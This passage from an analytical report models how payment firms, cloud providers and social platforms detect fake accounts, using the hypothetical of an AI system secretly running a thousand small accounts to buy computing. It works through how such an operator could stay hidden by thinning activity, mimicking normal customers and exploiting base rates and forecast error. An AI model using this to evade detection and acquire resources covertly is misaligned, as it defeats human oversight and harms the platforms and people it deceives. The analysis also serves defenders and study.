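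Meta's most impressive figure is its proactive rate. Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* puts it at 99.90 per cent for the fake accounts removed in the fourth quarter. If *F* is the number of accounts that Meta found first, and *U* the number it acted on after somebody reported them, then

proactive rate = F / (F + U).

Meta removed 1.1 billion fake accounts and found 99.90 per cent of them before users reported them, so about 1.1 million removals followed a report. Neither figure includes fake accounts that Meta never found, and the rate would be the same whether it had missed ten thousand or 100 million. The rate does show that Meta barely depends on users to find the fakes it removes, but it is no guide to how well Meta finds quiet accounts. Users report accounts that pester or cheat them, and have no reason to report one that does small jobs and pays its bills.

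The estimate of remaining fakes is more useful because it can come from a sample that includes accounts nobody has flagged. But a reviewer still has to recognise the fakes in that sample. Meta's definition of a fake account is also broad enough to include a personal profile made for a pet. The company says it prioritises fake accounts that seek to cause harm, so a thousand inoffensive ones would be a low priority.

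Meta could suspend accounts on weaker evidence, but it already makes mistakes that its users resent. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that automated moderation was deleting real people's Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that they could often appeal only to more AI. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average "enforcement precision" on Facebook at around 91 per cent at the end of June 2026. Precision normally means the share of actions that were correct, so about one action in eleven was a mistake. The figure covers enforcement in general, so precision on fake accounts may be higher or lower.

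Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the content people produced. This sounds far better than the precision figure, but both can be true because it is a share of everything posted, while precision is a share of what Meta acted against. Even the small percentage is a serious constraint for a platform of this size, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent among two billion account holders would mean that two million innocent people lost their accounts.

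Platforms don't always close the accounts they flag. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* cites a New York Times report that Meta lets advertisers collect between 8 and 32 strikes for financial fraud before it bans them. VAB, a trade body for television and video companies that compete with Meta for advertising, has an interest in making Meta look bad. But if the report is right, some accounts stay open long after Meta has good reason to distrust them.

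Meta has had clear successes in linking accounts. In 2025 it removed 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. In the last quarter of that year it also removed an Iranian network in which some accounts posed as political scientists and others spread their posts. The network had begun targeting English speakers that summer and had not yet built a real audience. Meta had outside help with some of this work. In October 2026 it joined 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries against West African scam networks, according to *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (Meta, 2026). But scams and propaganda are far more visible than an AI quietly earning and spending money.

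### What a fake account costs

Prices in the market for fake accounts offer a measure of platforms' checks that does not rely on the platforms' own counts. Sellers should charge more to get past a check that is harder to pass. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of text-message verification for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. Buyers of this service get the use of a phone number to receive the code that a platform sends to a new account.

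In the year to July 2025, the average phone verification cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, the University of Cambridge reports. Verifying a thousand accounts would cost $260 at the American price, less than the accounts together spend on computing in five hours. At the Japanese price it would cost $4,930, less than they spend in four days. The phone check may discourage a spammer who wants millions of accounts, but it would hardly deter an operator who expected to use each account for a year.

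These averages leave out failures. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large supplier and over 90 per cent with another. Much of the gap came from the type of number, because many platforms now recognise and block numbers that businesses can buy in bulk. At equal prices, the less reliable supplier would cost more than four times as much per working account. Dek adds that some platforms ban a network address after a failed registration, so a failed attempt can cost more than the price of the code.

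Prices also depend on factors other than a platform's checks. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. In the month before national elections, the price rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp, probably because demand increased. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering verifications from Russian numbers, though sellers based in Russia kept supplying numbers from other countries.

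The index covers only the cost of passing the telephone check. It includes payment apps and cryptocurrency exchanges, but an account there may also require a document, a face match or a card, and the cost of passing those checks can't be estimated from the price of a text message. The index also doesn't measure how long an account survives. The $260 is a minimum for the thousand accounts, and the cost could be many times higher at firms that verify identity properly.

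Platforms can find accounts through the sellers that supplied their phone numbers. In October 2025, European police shut down a service that rented out phone numbers and seized 1,200 devices holding more than 40,000 active SIM cards, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025). The Record's *SIM cards seized by Latvian state police* reports that the service had looked like a legitimate business. The authorities estimate that customers used it to create more than 49 million accounts. A platform that obtained the list of numbers could check which of its own accounts had used them, including accounts that had never set off an alert.

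## How detection scales when accounts are judged one at a time

A simple model can show how much depends on how often gatekeepers catch small, quiet accounts and how much on what happens after a catch. We made the model for this report as an illustration, and its figures are invented.

### The chance of exposure

Suppose an operator runs *n* accounts for *t* months. Each month, gatekeepers catch and close any given account with probability *h*, and the operator replaces every account it loses. The expected number of catches is *hnt*. If *n* is 1,000 and *h* is 0.5 per cent, gatekeepers catch about five accounts a month, or 60 a year. This barely slows the operator, because it still has 995 accounts while it replaces the five it lost.

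A catch does serious damage only if it leads to the other accounts. Let *q* be the probability that a single catch exposes the whole operation, for instance because an investigator finds the same device behind hundreds of accounts. The chance of getting through *m* catches without exposure is (1 − q)^m. If catches happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and averaging over that distribution gives

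chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−qhnt),

where exp(x) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The table applies this to a thousand accounts that each spend $40 a month, with *h* at 0.5 per cent.

| Chance that one catch exposes everything (*q*) | Chance of exposure within a year | Average time until exposure | Average spending before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 200 months | $8 million |
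| 2% | 70% | 10 months | $400,000 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 2 months | $80,000 |

An operator's average spending before exposure is the monthly amount per account divided by *qh*, so it doesn't depend on the number of accounts. An operator with twice as many accounts spends twice as fast but is exposed, on average, in half the time.

In practice, linkage (*q*) decides the outcome more than the catch rate (*h*) does. The formula contains *q* and *h* only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect, but gatekeepers have far more room to raise *q*. A firm that closes accounts without comparing them has a *q* close to zero, and it could raise *q* by doing more work on the accounts it has already caught. To raise *h* a hundredfold, it would have to catch half of the operator's accounts every month, using rules that would also catch many honest customers.

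The number of accounts and the time they run also affect the risk only through their product. A thousand accounts over one year and 500 over two years both add up to 12,000 account-months and carry the same risk. Smaller accounts need more account-months to gather the same amount. Two thousand accounts at $10 a month would take two years to reach the same $480,000, which makes 48,000 account-months. If *h* stayed the same, gatekeepers would catch 240 accounts instead of 60, and with *q* at 0.1 per cent the chance of exposure would rise from 6 to 21 per cent.

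*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used nearly the same formula to estimate how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. Grimes assumed that any single leak reveals everything, which amounts to setting *q* at 1, and a chance of about 7.7 in 100 million per week that any one participant gives the secret away. A hoax that needed the silence of 52,765 public health employees would then have an even chance of exposure within 171 weeks.

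*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how often a conspirator leaks a secret. That rate can't be used for accounts, because only people can leak secrets, but it might apply to people who knowingly lent their names to an AI system. At that rate, a thousand such people would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of exposing the scheme in a year. However, Grimes chose the rate to favour the conspirators, and he derived it from known scandals, so his sample leaves out conspiracies that nobody exposed.

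### Whether smaller accounts are harder to catch

So far, *h* has been the same for every account, but many checks pay more attention to large ones. Let *a* be an account's monthly activity, such as the dollars it spends, and suppose that

h = c × a^k.

Here *c* is the overall strictness of the check and *k* is how strongly it depends on size. If the operator's total activity *A* is fixed, each of its *n* accounts does A/n of it, and the expected number of catches per month is

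n × c × (A/n)^k = c × A^k × n^(1−k).

Spreading the same activity over more accounts reduces the number of accounts caught if *k* is above 1, leaves it unchanged if *k* is 1, and increases it if *k* is below 1. If the operator was losing five accounts a month and spread its $40,000 a month over 4,000 accounts instead of 1,000, it would then lose about one a month with *k* at 2, five with *k* at 1, and twenty with *k* at 0.

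We can sort the gatekeepers' checks by this rule. Firms have not published measurements of *k*, so the values below are judgements based on how each check works.

| Check | Likely *k* | Effect of spreading the same activity over more accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reports, minimum amounts for suspicious activity reports, amount and speed rules | Far above 1 around the limit | Fewer catches, and none once every account is below the limit |
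| Cloud quotas and alerts on large bills | Above 1 | Fewer catches |
| Statistical monitoring for changes in behaviour | About 2, falling to 0 for very small changes | Fewer catches at first, then more |
| Complaints from victims | About 1 | Little change, since the number of victims stays the same |
| Timing, navigation and content | Unclear, since a quiet account leaves less to measure | Unclear |
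| Device and network fingerprints | Near 0 | More catches |
| Telephone, document and face checks on every account | 0 | More catches, in proportion to the number of accounts |

The entry for statistical monitoring comes from the mathematics of detecting changes quickly. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) starts from the classical result that the best possible monitor notices a change after an average delay of about log(γ)/D, where γ is the average time between false alarms and D measures how far the new behaviour differs from the old. For small shifts in ordinary bell-curve fluctuations, D is proportional to the square of the shift, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect, which gives a *k* of 2.

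This advantage runs out when an adversary's behaviour comes close enough to normal. Ramtin and colleagues show that the delay then grows until it is comparable to γ. At that point the monitor flags the adversary about as often as it flags innocent people. It can't flag anyone less often than that, so *k* falls to 0 and every additional account adds to the expected number of flags. A related paper, *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025), finds a trade-off between stealth and impact, because an adversary that barely departs from normal does little damage per day.

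Both papers assume that behaviour changes at some point, which is not true of an account that has spent $40 a month since it opened.

Sorted this way, most of the bank rules look weak against this kind of activity, and the account-opening checks look strong. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014), a paper on suspicious links between users, points out that fraudsters who stay below detection thresholds can carry out just as many fraudulent actions by using more accounts.

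Opening checks set that price, which can be very low even when *k* is 0, as with telephone verification. The rule shows only the direction of a check's effect, and the size of the effect depends on *c*. Opening checks may be more useful for linking accounts, because a face or device that appears under several names raises *q* as well as *h*.

### Too many innocent accounts

A gatekeeper could raise *h* by making its monitor more sensitive, but this would also flag more innocent customers, who hold almost all of its accounts. A payment firm might have 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to the operator. If its monitor flagged half of the hostile accounts and 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones, it would produce 500 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so about one in 200 flagged accounts would be hostile. At half an hour per file, reviewing them all would take 28 people about a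 year.

Better detection would barely help, because even if the monitor flagged all 1,000 hostile accounts, only one alarm in 100 would be true. For half of the alarms to be true at the original detection rate, the firm would have to flag no more than one innocent account in 200,000.

This is the base-rate problem, and ignoring it is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies it to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. In Stefan Axelsson's example, a small site produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean that only about 2 per cent of alarms were true. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66 per cent would be true. If the software kept that lower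 false-alarm rate but detected only 70 per cent of intrusions, about 58 per cent of alarms would still be true.

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits intrusion detection systems more than their ability to recognise intrusions does. He worried that people who see too many false alarms will start to ignore all alarms. His evidence for this came from power stations, factories and ships, because nobody had tested it with intrusion detection. He also admitted that his figures for the number of intrusions were subjective, and that nobody had proven whether detection systems could meet his standard.

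The base-rate problem has persisted. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected. They later realised that the base rate explained this, but still preferred extra false alarms to missed attacks if analysts were available to sort them. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still lists the problem as a structural weakness of anomaly detection.

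A monitor could get around this problem by collecting evidence over time. Axelsson assumed that an intrusion touches only a few records, but he noted that someone using another person's account for a long time would leave many more. The thousand accounts would make at least 12,000 payments in a year. Each payment is very weak evidence, but a firm that combined many of them could have strong evidence. A firm could also delay its response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and it proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

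A reviewer who opens the right file still has to decide whether to close the account. *How to detect a salami slicer* (2020) treats a similar decision as a game between a thief who repeatedly takes small amounts and an account holder who sees only the combined total of the thefts and ordinary fluctuations. The account holder can shut the suspect out at any time, but has to weigh the cost of doing so against the losses it expects. In the thousand-account scheme, the gatekeeper has even less reason to act. The cloud provider loses nothing by serving an AI system that pays for its computing, and any harm would fall on somebody else. Closing the account would lose the provider $40 a month.

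### Reports that stop being informative

Governments try to correct this by fining banks that fail to report crime. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006) models how that can go wrong. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is money laundering. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes a transaction the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent one.

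If the fine is very low, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. A moderate fine makes it monitor and report only the transactions with a bad signal. A very high fine makes it report everything, because even a transaction with a good signal might turn out to be laundering. Suppose one transaction in 1,000 is laundering and the signal is right 95 per cent of the time. A report from a selective bank raises the probability of laundering from 0.1 to about 1.9 per cent, while a report from a bank that reports everything leaves it at 0.1 per cent. As fines increase, prosecutions therefore rise and then fall back to the level they would have had without any reports.

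Takáts found American data that fit this account. Fines rose steeply, and banks' suspicious activity reports grew faster after 2001, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This evidence is suggestive at best, because much else about law enforcement changed after the September 2001 attacks, and the argument holds only if the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant, which is hard to establish.

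Evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks that they did not. Inspected banks filed more reports as a result, both high-quality and poor, especially when the authorities followed up with some action. The two findings are compatible if more pressure could still improve reporting at the Italian banks. But the Italian study is stronger evidence because it has a comparison group, and it shows that a growing number of reports doesn't by itself prove that banks are crying wolf.

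Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would think before filing one. He also warned that technology could make the problem worse by making reports cheaper. Software that drafts reports automatically would have this effect.

His model predicts that banks would not report the thousand accounts. A bank fears a fine only for cases that might come to light, and prosecutors are unlikely to build a case on a $40 payment. Higher fines would mostly lead banks to file more reports about larger transactions, and the same investigators would have to review those too.

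### When catches are not independent

The exposure formula assumes that each catch is a separate event with the same small chance of revealing everything. Real catches often come in batches, for instance when a platform introduces a new rule and closes hundreds of accounts overnight. Suppose gatekeepers catch 600 of the operator's accounts in one year out of ten and none in the other nine, which still averages 60 a year. With *q* at 2 per cent, the chance of exposure in a given year is only about 10 per cent, compared with 70 per cent when catches are spread evenly. The operator is safer in most years but almost certain to be exposed in the year of the batch. Batches also make it easier to notice a connection between the accounts, because they all failed the same test on the same night.

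The formula also assumes that earlier catches don't affect later ones, so an operation that has survived 59 catches has the same chance of surviving the next one as it had at the start. Investigators who keep their files and compare them would do better. If they compare each new case with all earlier ones, *m* catches produce m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 60 catches produce 1,770. Each new catch therefore adds more risk of exposure than the one before. If each pair has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the connection, the chance of exposure is 35 per cent after six months and 83 per cent after twelve.

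These gains shrink when the files are split between firms. If the same 60 catches were divided equally among six firms that never shared their records, they would produce only 270 pairs, and the chance of exposure after a year would fall to 24 per cent. A firm that closes accounts and keeps no record of them gets no benefit from comparison. The operator may also learn to avoid whatever gave away the accounts it lost, in which case *h* would fall over time.

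Accounts run by a single AI model may also share faults, such as reacting to an unexpected error message in the same unusual way. A thousand people who lend out their accounts will make more varied mistakes. This argument is based on how such systems work, not on measurements, but the effect could be large. If a quirk appeared in all 1,000 hostile accounts and in one of every 10,000 innocent ones, about 11,000 accounts would show it at the firm with 100 million accounts. One in eleven of those would be hostile, which gives a reviewer a far better starting point than the earlier monitor's one in 200.

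This works only if the quirk is rare among honest customers. If ten million of them used agents built on the same model, their accounts would have the quirk too, and only about one in 10,000 accounts with it would belong to the operator.

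## How detection scales when records are pooled

Pooling records lets a firm use evidence that is too weak to justify an alert on any single account. If a million accounts each depart slightly from normal in the same direction, those departures add up, while ordinary variation among customers largely cancels out. The gain can be enormous, but it depends on conditions that the thousand-account scheme may not meet.

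### The square-root law

Suppose a payment firm watches the combined spending of *M* accounts. Spending on each account varies from month to month around a known average, and *s* is the standard deviation, the typical size of that variation. If accounts and months vary independently, the total over *T* months has a standard deviation of s√(MT). It grows only with the square root of the number of observations, because a high month in one account often offsets a low month in another. The firm raises an alarm when the total exceeds its expected value by more than *z* standard deviations. On average, an operator who adds spending to these accounts stays under the alarm only while the total excess is below

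z × s × √(MT).

With a million accounts, a standard deviation of $500 and an alarm at three standard deviations, the limit is $1.5 million in one month. An operator that takes four times as long can gather only twice as much. The limit is about $5.2 million over one year ($433,000 a month) and about $10.4 million over four years ($217,000 a month).

Nobody could detect this by looking at single accounts, because at the one-month limit the excess is $1.50 per account, while an honest customer's spending typically varies by $500. If the firm applied the same rule to each account separately, the limits on a million accounts would add up to about $5.2 billion a year. Pooling the records divides that total by the square root of the number of accounts, which is a thousand here.

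By the same arithmetic, the thousand accounts would be hard to detect. Together they spend $40,000 a month, while the monthly total of a million accounts fluctuates by $500,000, so the excess would take about 117 years to reach three standard deviations. A smaller pool would shorten the wait if it still included all of the operator's accounts. If the firm could narrow the pool to 10,000 such accounts, for instance by looking only at new customers who rent small machines, it would take 14 months.

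Information theorists study the same limit in covert communication, where a sender tries to pass a message over a noisy channel without an observer noticing the transmission. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, explain that the longest message that can escape notice grows with the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel, so the rate per use falls towards zero. The limit is similar for an operator hiding spending, because hidden activity at a steady rate adds up faster than the noise does.

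Bouette and colleagues extended this square-root law from bell-curve noise to many other kinds, and found one kind that makes covert communication impossible. If the noise is spread evenly over a fixed range, any added signal will sometimes push the result outside that range and reveal the sender. Customers' spending has no such limits, but honest customers almost never open accounts under several names with the same face, so a gatekeeper that checks for this has a similar advantage.

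Better information lowers the limit but does not remove it. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) models a warden who knows everything they could physically find out, including the sender's protocol and timing. The warden subtracts the best possible estimate of all legitimate traffic and tests what is left. The sender can still hide an amount that grows with the square root of time. How large that amount is depends on the remaining noise, including the warden's own estimation errors. Similarly, a bank that forecasts its customers' spending more accurately has a smaller *s* and can catch smaller totals over any period, but the total that escapes it still grows over time.

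### When the law fails

The square-root law holds only if the firm knows what normal activity looks like. Suppose it knows average monthly spending only to within $1 per account. An operator could then add $1 million a month across a million accounts indefinitely, because the firm could not tell the excess from an error in its own forecast. The hidden total would grow in proportion to time. With the figures above, the forecasting error limits detection more than random fluctuation does after little more than two months, and further months of data barely help.

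If customers spend $1,000 a month on average, an error of $1 is only 0.1%. Holidays, price rises and ordinary growth change real totals by far more than that. They also affect many accounts at once, so their effects don't cancel out when records are pooled, the way independent fluctuations do.

*From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) lists several ways a sender can escape the square-root law and hide messages at a steady rate. One relies on the warden's uncertainty about normal conditions, and another uses a friendly jammer, who adds noise the warden cannot predict. A boom in commercial AI agents could unintentionally help an operator in the same way, because honest activity would change too fast for a platform to know what was normal.

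Mimicry matters most for the thousand accounts. ZivariFard and colleagues show that on some channels a sender can mix the available signals so that the warden sees exactly the same pattern as when nobody is transmitting. No statistical test can then detect the message, however long the warden watches. The square-root law assumes that gathering resources shifts the records away from normal. But accounts that each spend $40 a month on computing, as a student might, need not change anything except the number of customers, and most firms welcome a thousand more customers.

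### Detecting a change of unknown date

A firm does not know when an operator started, so it cannot choose the right period to add up. The cumulative-sum test gets around this by keeping a running score. Let *x* be one month's excess over the expected total, measured in standard deviations, and let *δ* be the steady excess that the firm wants to catch. Each month the firm calculates

new score = max(0, old score + x − δ/2).

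In normal months the subtraction pulls the score back towards zero. Once a steady excess of *δ* begins, the score rises by an average of δ/2 a month until it crosses a threshold and sets off the alarm. To keep false alarms down to about one every *γ* months, the threshold has to be about log(γ)/δ. Dividing it by the monthly rise gives

delay ≈ 2 log(γ)/δ².

An operator that gathers *δ* standard deviations a month triggers the alarm after about 2 log(γ)/*δ*² months, so it takes about 2 log(γ)/*δ* standard deviations in total before the alarm. An operator that gathers a tenth as much each month takes ten times more before the alarm, but needs a hundred times longer.

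Suppose the firm accepts one false alarm every 1,000 months. An operator that adds $1.5 million a month to the million accounts sets off the alarm after about a month and a half, having gathered $2.3 million. At $150,000 a month, it goes undetected for almost 13 years and gathers $23 million. A slower operator therefore gathers more before it is detected, but an AI system that needs computing power this year cannot gain much by going slowly.

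At still lower rates, a genuine alarm would come no sooner than a false one, as with single accounts. The thousand accounts, at $40,000 a month in a pool of a million, are already in that range. The firm also needs to measure normal spending before the operator becomes active. Otherwise the baseline includes the operator's activity and there is no change to find.

Mobin Javed and Vern Paxson tried pooling on real records in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013). They studied attackers who guess passwords for remote logins from many computers at once. Each computer makes so few attempts that it resembles a user who has mistyped a password, so their detector starts with the rate of failed logins across the whole site. When that rate rises significantly, the detector marks the period as a probable attack and works out which computers took part. In eight years of records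 from a site with several thousand users, they found dozens of distributed attacks. Some lasted months, and a few succeeded.

This is strong evidence that pooling can expose slow, spread-out activity that checks on single sources would miss. But password guessing is unusually easy to detect this way. All the attackers targeted the same site, every wrong guess left a failed login, and honest users mistype their passwords at a fairly predictable rate. The thousand accounts log in with the right passwords and pay their bills, so they produce no equivalent of a failed login.

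### A few unusual accounts among many

A total across all accounts is a poor way to find a small group, because it mixes a few unusual accounts with many ordinary ones. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) examines how to tell whether a small, unknown fraction of many scores is slightly too high. One of its examples is a biological attack, which health officials would want to notice while a few places had slightly too many patients, before any had an obvious outbreak.

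Their test, higher criticism, develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5 per cent level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. A firm can make the same comparison with accounts. It gives each account a score for how unusual it is, counts the accounts above some level, and compares the count with what chance would produce:

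√n × (share of accounts above the level − *α*) / √(α(1 − α)),

where *n* is the number of accounts and *α* is the share that chance would put above the level. The test repeats this for many levels and keeps the largest result, so the firm need not know beforehand how many unusual accounts there are or how unusual they are.

Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a million scores and raised about one in a thousand of them by two standard deviations. That is the same proportion as the thousand accounts in a pool of a million. The higher criticism test clearly separated these simulations from others in which no score was raised.

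A simple sum would miss this group because it would show an excess of only two standard deviations. Counting extreme accounts would reveal it more clearly. Chance alone puts about 32 of a million accounts more than four standard deviations above normal, and the operator's accounts would add another 23. A firm that expected 32 and counted 55 would have good reason to investigate. About two in five of those 55 accounts would be the operator's, compared with one in 200 of those flagged by the single-account monitor in the previous section.

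Donoho and Jin also describe the point at which detection becomes impossible. Write the fraction of unusual accounts as n^(−β) and the amount by which their scores are raised as √(2r log n). For large *n*, detection is possible if *r* is above a boundary and impossible if it is below. The boundary is

- β − 1/2, when *β* is between 1/2 and 3/4;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when *β* is between 3/4 and 1.

In the first of these ranges, *k* unusual accounts among *n* have to be raised by more than √log(n/k²) standard deviations.

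| Accounts in the pool | Unusual accounts | Rise needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | Close to 0 |
| 1 million | 32 | 2.6 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 2.1 |

The boundary is exact only for infinitely large pools, and real firms would do worse. Chance alone puts about 4,700 of a million accounts more than 2.6 standard deviations above normal, so the 32 accounts in the second row would be very hard to detect. Donoho and Jin also find a range in which a test can establish that unusual scores exist but no method can identify them. In that range, a firm would have evidence of a scheme before it could justify closing any account.

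The calculation also assumes that honest scores follow a bell curve. When Donoho and Jin applied the test to data on gene activity, they first had to rescale the scores, because such scores often depart from the distribution that theory predicts. Customers' spending probably departs from it much more. If 3,000 honest accounts exceeded the four-standard-deviation level instead of 32, the operator's 23 would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in that number.

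A gatekeeper also needs a measure on which the operator's accounts tend to score at least slightly higher than honest customers' accounts. Spending would not work, because $40 a month is ordinary. A measure of how regularly the accounts act might work better, as long as few honest customers run their accounts with similar software.

### Groups of accounts with shared targets

Firms can also pool information about connections. These connections can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every account and everything an account can follow, review or pay, and a line for each follow, review or payment. A business that sells fake followers has a limited number of accounts and uses each for many customers, so its accounts and customers form an unusually dense block, in which a large share of the possible lines exist.

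In *FRAUDAR*, Hooi, Song and colleagues present an algorithm that finds such blocks. It starts with the whole graph and removes the least suspicious remaining dot, one at a time, until none are left. It then returns the most suspicious set it had along the way. A set's suspicion score is the number of lines in it divided by the number of dots. Lines to popular targets count for less, since a celebrity has many followers anyway. Fraudsters often try to look normal by also following people who have not paid them, but this does not lower the score because it removes no lines from the block.

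The researchers prove a limit on how much fraud can escape. If *m* fake accounts serve *n* customers, and at least a fraction *λ* of each customer's lines are fake, then the number of fake lines can be at most

2(m + n) × g × log(m/λ + c),

where *g* is the score of the set that the algorithm returned and *c* is a small constant. On data from the travel site TripAdvisor, 50 fake accounts reviewing between 100 and 1,000 products would have to leave out more than 98 per cent of the possible reviews. Each product would then get less than one fake review on average, which would hardly be worth paying for.

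The limit is weaker than it first appears because it rises with the number of fake accounts and the number of customers, so a fraudster with more accounts can also have more lines. It also depends on the graph, because a fraudulent block is hard to find if honest users form denser ones. The proof establishes only that no block can score more than twice as high as the one the algorithm returned. That block may be honest, so somebody still has to check it.

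Hooi and colleagues ran the algorithm on a record of Twitter from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, in which 68 per cent of the possible follows existed. To check the result, the researchers mixed a sample of these accounts with accounts from outside the block and labelled them without knowing which was which. They judged 57 per cent of the followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25 per cent of outside accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12 per cent of randomly chosen ones. Many accounts in the block had openly advertised services for buying followers and were still on Twitter seven years later.

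FRAUDAR used only the record of who followed whom to link thousands of accounts that the platform had not stopped. But more than 40 per cent of the sampled followers showed no clear sign of fraud, so a platform that automatically closed every account in the block might have punished many honest users.

Other tools use spectral methods, which summarise a huge graph by its strongest patterns and discard the rest. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* proves that such tools cannot detect a group below a certain size. On Twitter's graph, a tool that kept the 50 strongest patterns could miss 960 accounts that all followed the same 960 others. The fBox algorithm targets these missed groups by looking for accounts whose connections the strongest patterns do not explain. At its strictest settings, at least 93 per cent of the flagged Twitter accounts that the researchers sampled and labelled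 were suspicious.

At one of those settings, fBox flagged about 150,000 accounts. This is a poor estimate of the number of fake accounts, because the algorithm always flags a fixed share of the accounts with a given number of connections. The researchers could not calculate what share of all fake accounts it found.

Fraudsters can also make a block less dense by using more accounts. *HoloScope* (Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos, 2017) gives the density as 200/*a* when each customer wants 200 fake ratings and the fraudster has *a* accounts, however many customers there are. The density is 100 per cent with 200 accounts and 1 per cent with 20,000.

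HoloScope compensates by also using the timing and values of ratings. The researchers generated fake ratings and added them to data from a beer review site. HoloScope identified the fake accounts accurately at densities as low as about 3 per cent (6,000 accounts), while two rival tools needed a density of 50 per cent (400 accounts). However, the researchers gave the fake ratings the sudden bursts that HoloScope detects.

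They also prove that avoiding such bursts takes time. Suppose that ratings of an honest product never rise faster than a slope S₁ or fall faster than a slope S₂. The quickest way to add *N* ratings without exceeding either slope is to climb steadily to a peak and then decline, which makes a triangle on a graph of ratings over time. If Δt is the length of the periods in which the firm counts ratings, this takes at least

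√(2NΔt(S₁ + S₂)/(S₁S₂)).

A check for bursts mainly stops operators who are in a hurry. If the firm counts ratings daily and allows the count to rise or fall by two each day, an operator can add 200 fake ratings in 20 days and 800 in 40. Doubling the time therefore quadruples the number of fake ratings, whereas under the square-root law it would raise the number by only about 40 per cent.

*FraudTrap* (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research on what looks like the most extreme case of thinning. According to that research, a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo used 3 million fake accounts to follow only 20 people, with a different subset of the accounts following each. *FraudTrap* puts the density at 3.3 in a million, close to that of legitimate activity.

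That figure probably makes the campaign look better hidden than it was. If every account followed at least one of the 20 people, at least 5 per cent of the possible follows from the accounts to those people existed. A density of 3.3 in a million makes sense only if the calculation also counts possible links among the 3 million accounts themselves. A tool that counted only follows to the 20 people would have had a much denser pattern to detect.

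Ban and colleagues look for signs of fraud that remain when fake accounts have few links to the customers who pay for them. A fraudster has to reuse accounts to make money, so the customers end up with many of the same followers. The method therefore compares the customers with one another instead of looking at the accounts directly. In one example, 100 fake accounts and 50 customers had only 6.6 per cent of the possible links, yet all the customers the researchers sampled from this group shared followers with one another. The method can also take account of shared network addresses and matching times.

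### Accounts with no common target

All these graph methods rely on the accounts serving a limited set of customers, but the thousand accounts buy computing for their own operator. If they all use the same cloud provider, they share a target, but so do the provider's millions of honest customers. Their payments add a thousand lines among 1,001 dots, or about one per dot, compared with about 1,400 per dot in the block that FRAUDAR found on Twitter. A graph of who pays whom would therefore show nothing unusual.

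A firm might detect related accounts by graphing their links to devices, network addresses, telephone numbers and funding sources. A cloud provider can also see which of its rented machines exchange data. It would be very unusual for machines rented by a thousand apparently unrelated students to contact one another constantly.

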